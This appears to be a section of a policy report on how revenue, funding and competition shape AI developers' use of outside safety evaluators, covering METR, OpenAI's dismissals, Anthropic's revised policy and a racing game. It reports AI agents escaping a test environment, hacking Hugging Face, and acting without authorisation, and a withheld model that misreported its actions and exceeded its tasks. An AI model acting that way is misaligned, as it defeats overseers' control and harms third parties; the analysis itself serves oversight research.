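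Readers of AI evaluations face the same difficulty. If an evaluator puts a risk at 0.8% and discloses that the developer paid for the work, readers cannot tell whether to assume 1% or 3%. The increase in exaggeration may apply less to AI evaluators, because the student advisers were anonymous and had no careers to protect. Disclosure also lets journalists, donors and regulators object to conflicts they would otherwise not know about, a benefit the coin-jar experiment could not test.

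### Payment, time and publication in AI evaluation

Not all AI evaluators depend on developers' money. METR accepts no payment for evaluating companies' models. It also says it has taken no funding from AI companies and cannot accept donations from employees of the leading developers. Most of its income comes from donors, and a small part from a contract with the European Union's AI Office. METR can afford this policy, having raised about $71 million in funding commitments in the six months to August 2026, according to AI Engineer's *AI evaluation and safety research*.

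The companies do give METR a large quantity of free tokens, the units of text by which they usually charge for using a model. If a developer withdrew them, METR could buy tokens for the developer's public models but could not buy access to unreleased ones. An evaluator with donors like METR's therefore depends on developers more for access than for money.

Other evaluators do get paid. According to Kalkar and colleagues, outsiders usually test a leading developer's models either because the company has given them access or because it has commissioned and paid for the work. Payment creates a conflict of interest, but unpaid access can still come with limits on what the evaluator may report. Refusing all payment would also leave evaluation to organisations with rich donors. Donors who give because they fear advanced AI could prefer alarming results, a secondary interest opposite to a developer's.

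Complaints about testing time peaked in 2025. That April, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had given staff and outside groups only days to test some of its latest models, down from months. In November 2026, Kalkar and colleagues still listed very short deadlines among evaluators' problems, but their evidence for this dates from 2025. They also say that limits on time and information raise doubts about the closer access that Anthropic and OpenAI promised in September 2026. It is unclear how many days a typical evaluator now gets, and the number would be hard to interpret without knowing how much the evaluator had already learned about the model.

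Access has improved in at least some cases. For the first Frontier Risk Report, which METR published in 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR test models they were using internally and examine confidential evidence about how they controlled those models. METR could also read the models' chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. In September 2026, METR published a summary of its pre-release tests of Claude Opus 5.5.

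METR wrote a private report for each company, and the companies then approved which confidential evidence could appear in the public report. They had no editorial control over the rest. METR could therefore state a harsh conclusion, but a company might prevent it from publishing the evidence. Suppose testers find that a monitoring system misses 30% of a model's attempts to break the rules, and the company considers the figure confidential. If the public report said instead that the system "sometimes fails", it would be accurate but much less alarming.

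Advisers find it hard to get both knowledge and the freedom to speak. DeepMind Health's reviewers were free to publish but learned less about Alphabet as a result, while METR has learned more by accepting some secrecy. Whether METR was right to accept it depends on how often companies withhold evidence because it is embarrassing, and readers can't judge that from the published text.

### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

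Outside evaluators also rely on employees to tell them what to look for. In early October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak had been METR's main technical contact while it investigated how OpenAI's AI agents broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. Balesni had helped found Apollo Research before joining OpenAI. Wang co-led OpenAI's work on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use.

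The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI dismissed three people for allegedly sharing confidential information with an outside safety organisation. thezvi's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* reproduces a spokesperson's statement that the three had mishandled sensitive information outside established procedures.

On October 8 the researchers published a letter to OpenAI's board-level safety committee and two of its other advisory groups. Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* that they did not believe they had ever gone beyond their jobs in dealing with outsiders. They said the investigation was unprecedented and OpenAI was developing its policies as it went along. Balesni had been working on an agreement between companies to keep AI models' reasoning readable. He said he had discussed this work with directors and senior executives, and had removed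 sensitive details from documents before sharing them.

Wang, by contrast, had access to an executive's email for recruiting, and said she had asked the IT department to remove that access when she no longer needed it. The department didn't, and she accidentally opened a sensitive message, which she reported within minutes. The three also denied leaking information for a news story about new model designs whose reasoning would be harder to read.

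They asked OpenAI to keep its promise to bring outside assessors into the company, to preserve the ability to monitor its models, and to state clearly how employees may work with outside safety groups. They feared the company would use their dismissal as an excuse to end or restrict its work with METR.

Korbak said on X that OpenAI had told him in person that it fired him for the way he communicated with METR, but had not said what he did wrong or put anything in writing. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he wrote, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). He believed the real reason was his warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor its models. CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026) reports that Balesni similarly said the company had dismissed the researchers for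 putting safety above its near-term corporate interest.

OpenAI replied the next day that the three had broken "clear policies on handling sensitive information". It also said it had found a significant breach of trust beyond what the letter described, but did not specify the breach. The company denied that it had ever dismissed anyone for raising concerns, and said it was completing contracts with outside assessors. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* prints the full statement.

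The two accounts are partly compatible. A company can have a clear written policy and a working culture in which people ignore it, particularly during an emergency, and employees may then honestly believe they are following the rules. Outsiders cannot assess OpenAI's reference to something worse. OpenAI may have legal reasons to withhold the details, but it is asking the public to take a serious accusation on trust. The researchers have their own reputations to defend, and they may not know everything the investigation found.

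Money could have played a part. Balesni was promoting an agreement to avoid models with unreadable reasoning, which would cost OpenAI revenue if such models turned out to be cheaper or more capable. But any technology company would punish an employee who gave away trade secrets, and its reasons would be largely commercial. A commercial motive for enforcing confidentiality is therefore not evidence that money distorted a safety commitment, unless OpenAI enforced the rules selectively to keep evaluators from learning about risks.

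The most useful comparison would be with employees who shared equally sensitive information with suppliers or customers. If OpenAI usually gave those employees a warning, dismissing people who shared it with a safety organisation would look like retaliation. The written policy and a list of what each researcher disclosed would also help, but none of this is public. OpenAI signed agreements with METR and other assessors the following month, which counts against the theory that it wanted to get rid of them.

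The dismissals can affect advice even if OpenAI was entirely in the right. Employees who don't know exactly what the three did wrong may decide it is safest to tell evaluators as little as possible, and an evaluator can't ask for a document unless someone has mentioned that it exists. OpenAI could reduce this effect fairly easily by publishing the rules for such conversations, as the researchers requested.

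### Whether reputation keeps evaluators honest

The main argument against this suspicion is that developers hire evaluators mainly for their credibility. Customers and governments may believe a respected organisation's test results, but they will stop believing an organisation that approves everything. OpenAI, for example, still published research with Apollo Research after Apollo's warning about Claude Opus 4.

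The threat of losing future work restrains evaluators only if their mistakes are likely to come to light. Suppose an evaluator would earn an extra $1 million by keeping a developer happy, but would lose $10 million of future work if the public found out that it had overlooked a serious danger. In purely financial terms, leniency is profitable if the chance of exposure is below 10%. If a careless evaluator fails to notice that a chatbot insults its users, people will find out within days, but a model that could help someone cause a rare catastrophe may be on sale for years without anyone learning that the tests were poor.

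The people who choose the evaluator must also want an accurate one. In *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, Deck and Tracy ran a version of the coin-jar experiment with advisers who had reputations to protect. They concluded that requiring disclosure could make the bias worse, and might be unnecessary where advisers compete for clients. Those clients, however, would themselves lose money by believing bad advice. A developer chooses its evaluator, but much of the harm from a poor evaluation falls on its customers and on strangers. In such a market, a reputation for leniency can also be valuable, as it was in Gujarat.

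Even there, Duflo and colleagues found some sign that auditors known for accuracy could charge more. They thought reputation would work better in markets with only a few large auditors, but would not be enough without regulators. They cite a comparison of two credit-rating agencies, one paid by the companies it rated and the other by investors. The agencies' ratings of the same companies differed more when the first agency plausibly had more business at stake. Arthur Andersen was one of the best-known accounting firms, yet it failed to correct or expose Enron's inflated profits. The firm collapsed only after investors had relied on the accounts.

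Finally, the evaluator must be able to survive losing a client. There are only a few leading AI developers, so an evaluator that lives on their fees could lose much of its income by offending one. METR is in a much stronger position because its donors have reason to value its candour. But a developer could still keep its unreleased models from METR and hire a more accommodating evaluator, and it would face few consequences unless its customers or a regulator cared who did the work.

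## How revenue and competition affect what companies do with a warning

Even when an evaluator resists pressure to be lenient and gives a blunt warning, the company may not heed it. It can instead discount the evidence, rush ahead with less testing, or rewrite the commitment that the evidence would trigger. Commercial incentives can encourage any of these responses, but each can also have an honest explanation. Outsiders know most about rewritten commitments because companies publish them. Evidence of discounting and rushing is mainly in private messages.

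### Discounting the evidence

How far a company believes a warning can depend heavily on how often it assumes the evaluator raises false alarms. Suppose managers think a new model has a 1% chance of a serious fault, and then an evaluator reports one. If the evaluator catches 80% of real faults and raises a false alarm about 10% of sound models, the chance of a fault rises to about 7.5%. If the managers instead assume a false alarm rate of 40%, it rises only to about 2%. The evaluator's past reports would show which rate is more accurate. If the managers settled on 40% after learning what a delay would cost, and nothing in those reports supported it, money probably influenced their estimate.

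A rule about doubtful evidence can limit this kind of discounting. Under version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), if the company could not show that a model was safely below a danger threshold, it would act as though the model had crossed it. This rule mattered for biological weapons. Anthropic reported that by February 2026 its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge. The company could therefore no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests did not establish that it was high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were ambiguous, and such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish. When evidence stays this unclear, requiring the company to prove safety leads to stronger safeguards, while requiring its advisers to prove danger leads to release.

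Companies also discount warnings when little revenue is at stake. A New York Times investigation of September 2026, reprinted in full by DT Next, describes how OpenAI treated two groups of outside security researchers. In July the security company Hacktron told OpenAI that it had found a way into OpenAI's systems with the help of an Anthropic model. OpenAI's chief information security officer, Dane Stuckey, wrote that it was "pretty sad" that the researchers had gone to such lengths. He later apologised, and OpenAI paid them $6,500. In September the nonprofit Objective-See Foundation reported a flaw that could expose a user's private ChatGPT conversations on a compromised device. The report made little progress until one of the researchers contacted Stuckey and friends at the company, who responded quickly. OpenAI then fixed the flaw and paid the group $500.

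Fixing these flaws hardly threatened OpenAI's income. Irritation and a poor system for handling reports explain how the company received them better than money does, and both could just as easily affect how a company treats a warning about a valuable product.

### Warnings that threatened the schedule

*OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that two OpenAI employees emailed top executives to say the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. The executives told them that the tests needed to move as quickly as possible so that the models could be released on time. According to the employees, OpenAI added no further security measures. Months later, in July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that some of its models had escaped a test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face.

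Drew Pusateri, an OpenAI spokesperson, replied that the company took security concerns seriously and had internal channels for reporting them. He said it kept improving its security practices but recognised "a need to move faster". He also said it had slowed some of its AI development. In the comments the newspaper printed, he did not dispute the exchange with the employees.

The reporters saw some of the messages, so this is better evidence than recollection alone. But the employees are unnamed, and the newspaper is suing OpenAI over copyright. Large companies also receive many internal warnings, and reporters mostly hear about those that came before an accident. Nobody has shown that the monitoring these employees wanted would have prevented the escape.

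If the account is accurate, though, it is unusually direct evidence of commercial pressure. Executives reportedly gave the release date as their reason, whereas in most disputes outsiders have to infer that money mattered. A release date can also depend on factors such as available computing power, but a company keeps to one largely because it wants to sell the product.

It is less clear that the hurry distorted a commitment. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires a model with high ability in cyberattacks to have strong security controls during development, and safeguards against acting contrary to its developers' intentions before OpenAI uses it on a large scale internally. If the models had reached that level and the missing monitoring was part of those protections, OpenAI let a launch date influence something it had promised to decide on safety grounds. Otherwise, the executives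 may have made a bad decision without breaking a promise. The test results and the dates of the emails would probably settle this.

Faster releases make the time spent on each safety test harder to justify. In a July 2026 memo that PYMNTS quotes from Wired, OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, wrote that the company was training models much faster and that "release cycles have come down greatly". He said this had made safety work harder to coordinate than ever before. A three-week test fills a quarter of a twelve-week cycle but three quarters of a four-week one, so managers who would once have readily allowed three weeks may start asking whether one would be enough.

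David Robinson, who worked on OpenAI's preparedness framework during more than three years at the company, made a broader criticism after he left. In an Atlantic article quoted by People Matters, he wrote that OpenAI "sprints from one launch to the next" without enough care. AI companies generally release a system and strengthen its safeguards as problems appear, which Robinson thought was no longer good enough for such powerful systems. He wanted the companies to work more like nuclear power plants or busy airports, with several layers of protection so that one person's mistake cannot cause a disaster.

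OpenAI answered that it pauses training or holds back models when it needs to slow down, and it had recently withheld one, GPT-6.1 Astra. Robinson's view that rules alone are insufficient deserves some weight because he helped write OpenAI's rules. But he was describing a culture rather than a particular decision, and a hurried culture can come from ambition, a sincere belief in learning from early releases, or the need for revenue.

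Accounts also differ on what happened to OpenAI's team for assessing catastrophic risks. The Financial Times reported in August that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team at the end of July. In *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*, Constantin (2026) repeated the report and called the timing significant because the company was preparing to sell shares and had just had a serious security failure. OpenAI replied the next day, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team." It said that research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all reported to its head of safety, Saachi Jain. The Financial Times did not withdraw its story.

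Both sides agree that separate people now lead the work on each subject, but they disagree about whether those people still form a team. Chen argued in July that safety staff who worked closely with researchers would influence launches earlier and more directly, which is plausible. But a specialist in biological risk may miss a danger that arises only in combination with a model's hacking ability. The published framework makes the Safety Advisory Group responsible for reviewing safeguards and includes no commitment to keep a particular team, so even disbanding the team completely would not by itself have violated the framework.

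The two employees and Robinson were OpenAI staff, so their experience is only indirect evidence of how the company treats outside advice. That evidence is mostly discouraging, because staff can see how a test runs and can write to the executives in charge, while an outside evaluator usually sees less and hears about the schedule later. If employees could not get better monitoring because of a release date, an evaluator who wants another two weeks of testing may well be refused too. But executives constantly hear concerns from staff and have to turn many down. A formal objection from a respected evaluator is rarer, and riskier to ignore if the evaluator can publish.

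### OpenAI's exception for careless rivals

In December 2023 OpenAI promised to deploy a model only if its risk after safeguards scored "medium" or lower. In April 2025 it replaced this with a promise not to deploy a model of "High" capability until safeguards had "sufficiently" minimised the danger of severe harm. A model has "High" capability if it could significantly increase an existing danger of severe harm, meaning the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

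OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) also announced an exception under which OpenAI "may adjust" its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm rigorously that this had happened. It could then lower its safeguards in the same area of danger, provided that doing so did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also have to announce the change and remain more protective than the rival. Fortune (2025) reported that critics objected to the exception. The Decoder noted that the new framework followed reports that OpenAI had greatly shortened its safety reviews.

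There is a reasonable argument for the exception. If a rival's unguarded model already helps 90 of every 100 would-be attackers, OpenAI's safeguard can stop at most the other ten. It may also block biologists with legitimate questions, and at some point that inconvenience may outweigh the protection.

The condition that OpenAI stay more protective than the rival would still allow large cuts to its safeguards. Suppose safeguards could be scored from 0 to 100, with OpenAI's at 90 and the rival's at 40. OpenAI could drop to 41 and still meet the condition. If every developer adopted the same exception, they could all lower their safeguards to just above those of the least careful company. Only the condition about overall risk would prevent such a large drop, and OpenAI would decide for itself which increases in risk were meaningful.

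Weaker safeguards do not make OpenAI's own model safer, so the company could gain from the exception only through lower costs, higher sales or more convenience for users. Commercial incentives could therefore influence when OpenAI uses the exception, but it is too early to call the exception a distortion. OpenAI stated it in advance and limited it to dangers that a rival has already increased. How OpenAI uses it would be better evidence. If a rival's release led OpenAI to lower the safeguards on a best-selling product but not on a similar one that earned little, money would be the likely reason.

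### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's change in February 2026 went further because it altered the ordinary rule as well as the exception. The company had described its 2025 policy as a commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm unless" it had measures to keep the risk acceptable. If a model in training became capable enough to need stronger protection against theft, the company promised that "we will pause training until" it had that protection. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) instead lists the safeguards the whole industry should adopt and adds, "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally."

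The old promise was weaker than it looked, because Anthropic could use temporary safeguards if they gave the same level of assurance, and it expected stronger restrictions to be rare. The promise also had the escape clause about competitors, which Williams and Freund show expanding over time. In 2023 the clause covered only an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version of the policy extended it to any developer that passed a danger threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protection. Before 2026 Anthropic started from strong safeguards and could lower them if competitors' safeguards were weaker. For future models it now starts from weaker safeguards and strengthens them if competitors do the same or if it has a clear lead.

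Anthropic still promises to delay when it is clearly ahead. It also promises that if every competitor that has, or is close to having, a highly capable model can make a strong case that it has contained the risk of catastrophe, Anthropic will delay until it can do the same. Neither promise covers the situation Anthropic says it fears, a close race in which at least one company is careless.

METR, which Anthropic credits with introducing this kind of policy, anticipated the problem. Its 2023 proposal allowed a careful developer to continue if other companies' progress had made the risks unacceptably high and it had exhausted other ways of preventing them, including intensive lobbying for regulation. But the developer would have to tell its staff, its board and governments explicitly that its work was no longer safe. Anthropic's new policy keeps much of this openness, but the company no longer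 has to exhaust the other ways of preventing the risks first. It promises to acknowledge when its models pose significant risks, even if competitors' models are just as dangerous, and to describe what it has done to encourage regulation.

Anthropic changed its policy mainly because it feared falling behind less careful companies. It also doubted that it could meet the highest standards alone, and cited a report by the research organisation RAND that described the strongest level of security as "currently not possible". Anthropic could instead have defined the stricter safeguards so loosely that it could easily comply, but it rejected this as contrary to the spirit of the policy. Outsiders would have found loose definitions harder to detect than an open change.

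One test of the change is whether Anthropic weakened only the promises that its argument covers. Fear of falling behind can explain why it dropped a promised pause of months or years. It explains less well why the company dropped its promise to write a case explaining how it had reduced the risks from models pursuing the wrong goals, which applied to models that could do all the work of a junior researcher at Anthropic. Williams and Freund note that the company no longer commits to writing this case, although its new risk reports may include some of the same analysis. Writing it would take little time, unless Anthropic doubted that it could make a convincing case and would have had to stop without one.

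This change looks more like an honest correction than a distortion, because Anthropic published both versions, explained the difference and kept the safeguards it already had. But Anthropic gave competition as its reason, and a company that sells its models also loses income when it falls behind. Revenue may therefore have influenced the change, even though Anthropic was open about it.

### A game of two companies

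The argument about competition predates both companies. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a level of skill and chooses how many safety precautions to take. Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest skill minus precautions wins, and its precautions determine the chance that its AI is safe. A team can therefore make up for a lack of skill by taking more risk. In the model, danger tends to grow with the number of teams and with how much they dislike the idea of another team winning, especially if risk-taking matters more than skill.

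*Racing to the precipice* finds that information about teams' positions can make the race more dangerous. A team that knows a rival is just behind can see that it must cut precautions to stay ahead, while a team that knows nothing about its position has less reason to cut them. AI companies publish test scores with almost every release, so they know a good deal about each other's abilities.

A simpler game shows when competition would lead a company to ignore a warning. Suppose two companies have similar new models, and a respected evaluator has told both that the models need several more months of work. If both wait, each earns, say, $10 billion. If only one releases its model, it earns $14 billion minus its expected losses from accidents, lawsuits and damaged trust, and the company that waited earns $4 billion. If both release, each earns $10 billion minus those expected losses.

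| Expected cost of harm | If the other heeds: heed or release | If the other releases: heed or release | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 10 or 11 | 4 or 7 | Release, whatever the other does |
| 5 | 10 or 9 | 4 or 5 | Do the same as the other |
| 7 | 10 or 7 | 4 or 3 | Heed, whatever the other does |

At a cost of 3, both companies release and earn 7 each, although each would have earned 10 if both had waited. At a cost of 7, both wait, and neither needs a promise from the other. At a cost of 5, each company's choice depends on how likely it thinks its rival is to release. If it puts that chance at *p*, it expects to earn 10 − 6*p* by waiting and 9 − 4*p* by releasing, so waiting is better if *p* is less than one half.

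Public commitments therefore matter most in the middle case. A company can make waiting the better choice for its rival by credibly promising to wait, and can make it the worse choice by weakening that promise. Williams and Freund worried that other developers would lower their commitments after Anthropic changed its policy, since many had modelled their policies on earlier versions of it.

A direct agreement to wait would help too. In September 2026 Sam Altman told staff that OpenAI was willing to slow down alongside its rivals, according to a New York Times report in The Irish Times. The companies feared that an agreement among themselves could break antitrust law, according to two people with knowledge of the matter cited in the same report. A statement of willingness is also weaker than a commitment, and at a cost of 3, a company would gain by persuading its rival to wait and then releasing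 its own model.

The company in this game considers only its own losses. Suppose a release would do 20 units of expected harm to everyone. The company releases if it would bear 15% of that harm, a loss of 3, but waits if it would bear 35%, a loss of 7. The evaluator's warning and the danger are the same in both cases, so better evidence alone might not change the company's decision.

The game leaves out much of what real companies face. They compete again with every new model, so one that ignores a shared warning may lose its rivals' cooperation later. An accident at one company could also bring strict regulation for all of them, including those that waited. That would make waiting alone less attractive than it is in the game, but it would also give every company a reason to want its rivals to be careful.

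### Whether pausing alone helps careless rivals

Companies that reject a pause often reply that it would only hand the lead to a less careful competitor. This can be true, depending on how much the pause would improve safety and how much of their lead they would lose.

Suppose, as in the race model, that only the first very powerful system matters. A careful company's system would have a 1% chance of causing a disaster and its rival's a 2% chance, and the careful company has a 60% chance of finishing first. The overall risk is 1.4% (0.6 × 1% + 0.4 × 2%). A pause that halves the careful company's own risk but lowers its chance of finishing first to 45% reduces the overall risk to about 1.3%. If the pause instead lowers that chance to 35%, the overall risk rises to about 1.5%, and continuing would have been safer. But if the rival's system also has a 1% risk, even that pause reduces the overall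 risk, from 1% to about 0.8%.

The reply is weaker when several companies' models are in use at once, as chatbots are today. A careless rival's model may then be dangerous whether or not the careful company pauses, and the pause removes one source of danger for a while. The pause would make matters worse only if it changed what the rival does, or if the careful company lost influence that it would have used to improve safety elsewhere.

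If two leading companies each continue because they think the other is more careless, at least one of them is mistaken. Both may also fear a third company, which is a better reason to continue. The Irish Times reported that Chinese start-ups have produced competitive models, and an agreement among American companies would not bind them. Even so, a company several months ahead of every rival could pause for a few weeks without losing its lead.

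A company that sincerely believes competition prevents it from pausing should want rules that bind its competitors too. Williams and Freund thought in early 2026 that Anthropic was doing less to win stronger regulation than its own argument required. In September, Dario Amodei publicly called for AI companies to improve their models more slowly. Altman and Elon Musk quickly agreed, and Demis Hassabis, the chair of Google DeepMind, also supported the effort. This makes it harder to dismiss the argument about competition as an excuse, though a company gives up much less by supporting a slowdown that applies to everyone than by pausing alone.

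A company that pauses alone might also persuade others to act. Williams and Freund argue that a pause would have been a credible signal that Anthropic considered the risks serious, because it would have cost the company so much. Publishing a report saying the risks are unacceptable while still selling the model is far less likely to persuade them. If the evidence were still ambiguous, though, governments and competitors might decide that the company had panicked or was behind schedule.

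Most people who warn a company do not ask it to give up its lead. The two OpenAI employees wanted better monitoring of tests, and an evaluator may want only two more weeks with a model. A company can often meet such requests while its research continues, so fear of careless rivals is a poor reason to refuse them.

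## When customers and investors favour caution

An evaluator who asks for two more weeks with a model may have support from the company's customers and investors. A dangerous or unreliable product can drive buyers away, bring lawsuits and lower the company's value, so a delay sometimes saves more money than it loses. Investors objected to adult mode for roughly this reason. If such pressure were strong for every kind of harm, safety partners would rarely need to persuade anyone, and commercial incentives would usually help companies keep their commitments.

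### Why a dangerous product can lose money

Businesses let AI agents work on their code, documents and accounts, so they soon notice if an agent deletes the wrong files or misreports what it did. Many of Anthropic's customers can leave at short notice. The Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* reports that the company's five largest customers supplied about 25% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026. Revenue in those months was $33.24 billion, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026), so the five paid about $1.7 billion each on average. Losing one of them over a rash release could easily cost Anthropic more than delaying a model for a few weeks.

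Customers can also leave for a rival with a better model, which makes delay expensive. The threat of losing them favours caution on balance only if they mind faults more than they want improvements.

Lawsuits can cost more than lost customers. In August 2026 Meta agreed to pay up to $18 billion to resolve concerns about children's safety. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* reports that Meta had spent years resisting shareholders who tried to raise the subject. A feature that earned $1 billion a year would take eighteen years to cover that sum. Regulators' fines are often much smaller. In 2012 Google paid $22.5 million over a charge that it had violated the privacy of people using Apple's Safari browser, which was a record civil penalty at the time but trivial for Google. A regulator can also make a company change or withdraw a product, which may hurt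 the company more than the fine.

The argument for caution gets stronger as companies grow. A start-up with few customers may have little to lose from a risky release, but the owners of a company worth $1.5 trillion lose $15 billion if its value falls by 1%. Anthropic's seven founders own about 10% of it, according to The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026), so such a fall would cost them $1.5 billion together. In the two-company game, losses like these can make waiting the better choice whatever the rival does. However, the founders would gain just as much from a popular launch that raised the company's value by 1%. Their shares give them a reason to care about whatever moves the price, which in such a young company is often growth.

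### OpenAI withholds GPT-6.1 Astra

On September 28, 2026, OpenAI said it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to launch in October as part of ChatGPT and its coding tool, Codex. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that the model behaved more deceptively in internal tests than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra. In some tests it did not accurately disclose what it had done. It also tended to go beyond its authorized tasks without checking first.

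Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model was less prone than its predecessor to "model laziness", which includes giving up when a task gets hard. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns* reports that the model also tried to use outside tools even when doing so could create safety risks. The two findings may be connected, since a model that gives up less easily has more occasion to look for a way around an obstacle. Jain said anything to do with safety involves a trade-off, and that the model "didn't quite meet the bar".

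In August, OpenAI paused parts of the development of GPT-6 Astra. According to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026), this may have been the first public example of a leading developer slowing a model specifically because of concerns about hacking. OpenAI released the model on September 3.

OpenAI probably gave up only modest sales by withholding GPT-6.1 Astra. It released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on November 17, so customers waited at most seven weeks longer for a new flagship. OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $50 billion that autumn, or $6.7 billion every seven weeks. If the new model would have raised that by a tenth, which is a guess, withholding it cost about $670 million. OpenAI was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, and a scandal that took 1% off that would have cost its owners $12.5 billion. On these numbers, waiting was better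 for investors if the release had more than about a 5% chance of causing such a scandal.

That chance looks plausible given what OpenAI's agents had done that summer. In July they had broken into Hugging Face, and OpenAI had recently admitted that other agents had browsed US government websites without authorisation. On September 20 another agent reached the internet without permission and ran for about two and a half hours, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI launches GPT-6.1 Sol, a cheaper AI model with near-flagship performance*. OpenAI would have found it very hard to defend releasing a model it knew tended to exceed its permissions if that model had then broken into something.

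The delay may have cost OpenAI more than $670 million. By October, the company had told investors that its annualised revenue had reached $50 billion and would rise to $70 billion by the end of the year, according to a Reuters source cited by The Paypers. If OpenAI was counting on the new flagship for part of that growth, it may have lost more than a tenth of seven weeks' sales.

OpenAI also had another model to sell, GPT-6.1 Sol, which it released on September 29, a day after the cancellation. It said the model nearly matched GPT-6 Astra in coding, computer use and professional work. *Introducing GPT-6.1 Sol* gives the price as $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, a fifth of what GPT-6 Astra cost. Many customers who wanted a better model for their money therefore got one that week.

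GPT-6.1 Sol was safer than the model it replaced, GPT-6 Sol, but less safe than the existing flagship, GPT-6 Astra. It failed 4.3% of stress tests of safe computer use, compared with 17.4% for GPT-6 Sol and 2.4% for GPT-6 Astra, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI’s new GPT-6.1 Sol gets surprisingly close to Astra*. In another test, it tried to get around a warning 23.5% of the time, compared with 64.4% for GPT-6 Sol and 17.4% for GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI evidently did not require each new model to match its safest one. GPT-6.1 Astra's results on the same two tests would show how far that model fell below the safety standard.

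According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the replacement flagship cost customers 20% less than GPT-6 Astra and did better on several tests of professional work. OpenAI also strengthened its monitoring for unauthorised actions, according to CoinGape's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol With Major AI Performance Upgrades*. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) noted that the launch came days before Anthropic's stock market debut. The date may be a coincidence, but OpenAI had good commercial reasons not to let the gap last much longer.

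No public account describes an outside safety partner playing any part in the decision. CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026) attributes the concerns to researchers doing internal testing. The newsletter Transformer reported that the UK AI Security Institute had tested GPT-6 Astra before its release, and those findings may have helped OpenAI's staff know what to look for in the next version. But the public record shows only that OpenAI listened to its own staff, which doesn't establish that it would have listened to an outside evaluator who found a fault they had missed.

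The decision is still the best counterexample to the charge that AI companies put launches ahead of safety. OpenAI gave up an improved flagship during a close race and a funding round, and said why. But the fault also made the model a worse product. A law firm doesn't want an agent that exceeds its instructions and then gives a false account of its work, so OpenAI's safety staff and its sales staff had reason to agree. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes another model, GPT-6 Astra, as the company's first to reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability, which means that with the right tools it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. Customers had much less reason to mind that ability, and OpenAI released the model after strengthening its protections against misuse. OpenAI may have judged correctly that those protections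 were good enough. But one would also expect these two decisions from a company that is most careful about the faults its customers notice.

### Which harms the market punishes

Customers, courts and investors can discipline a company only if somebody notices the harm and can trace it to the company's product. The cost to the company also has to arrive, or at least become foreseeable, while today's investors and managers still have money in it. And the people harmed must be able to sue or stop buying. These conditions hold quite well for a faulty coding agent, but poorly for emotional dependence and worse for a rare catastrophe.

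| Harm | Visible | Traceable to the company | Soon enough for investors | Victims can sue or leave |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty coding agent | Usually | Usually, from logs of its actions | Within days or weeks | Yes, if they are business customers |
| Slow emotional dependence | Partly, and users may welcome it | Seldom, because loneliness has many causes | Often only after years | In principle, but dependent users tend to stay |
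| Rare catastrophe | Only when it happens | Perhaps not | Perhaps never while they own shares | Mostly strangers, whose losses could exceed the company's value |

A coding agent can also do harm that is harder to punish. Suppose it leaves a small security flaw in a customer's software and a thief exploits the flaw a year later. The customer may never learn that an AI wrote the faulty line, or may have approved it. Agents can harm people who aren't customers, too. Hugging Face could complain about OpenAI's intrusion and go to court, but a smaller victim might not notice the break-in.

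A user who is emotionally dependent on an AI looks like a satisfied customer. They keep paying and give good ratings until something goes badly wrong. Courts mainly see the worst cases, such as suicides, and the company pays nothing for the much larger number of people who have merely drifted away from their friends.

Delay makes these costs look smaller. At an annual discount rate of 10%, a $10 billion settlement ten years from now is equivalent to about $3.9 billion today. An investor who intends to sell next year may care even less. Most people who held Anthropic shares before the listing must wait up to 180 days to sell all of them, and the founders must wait up to a year. If buyers can foresee the lawsuits, they will pay less for the shares now, and the early sellers will lose money. But Meta's shareholders warned the company for years before the settlement, so even foreseeable costs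 may not change what a company does.

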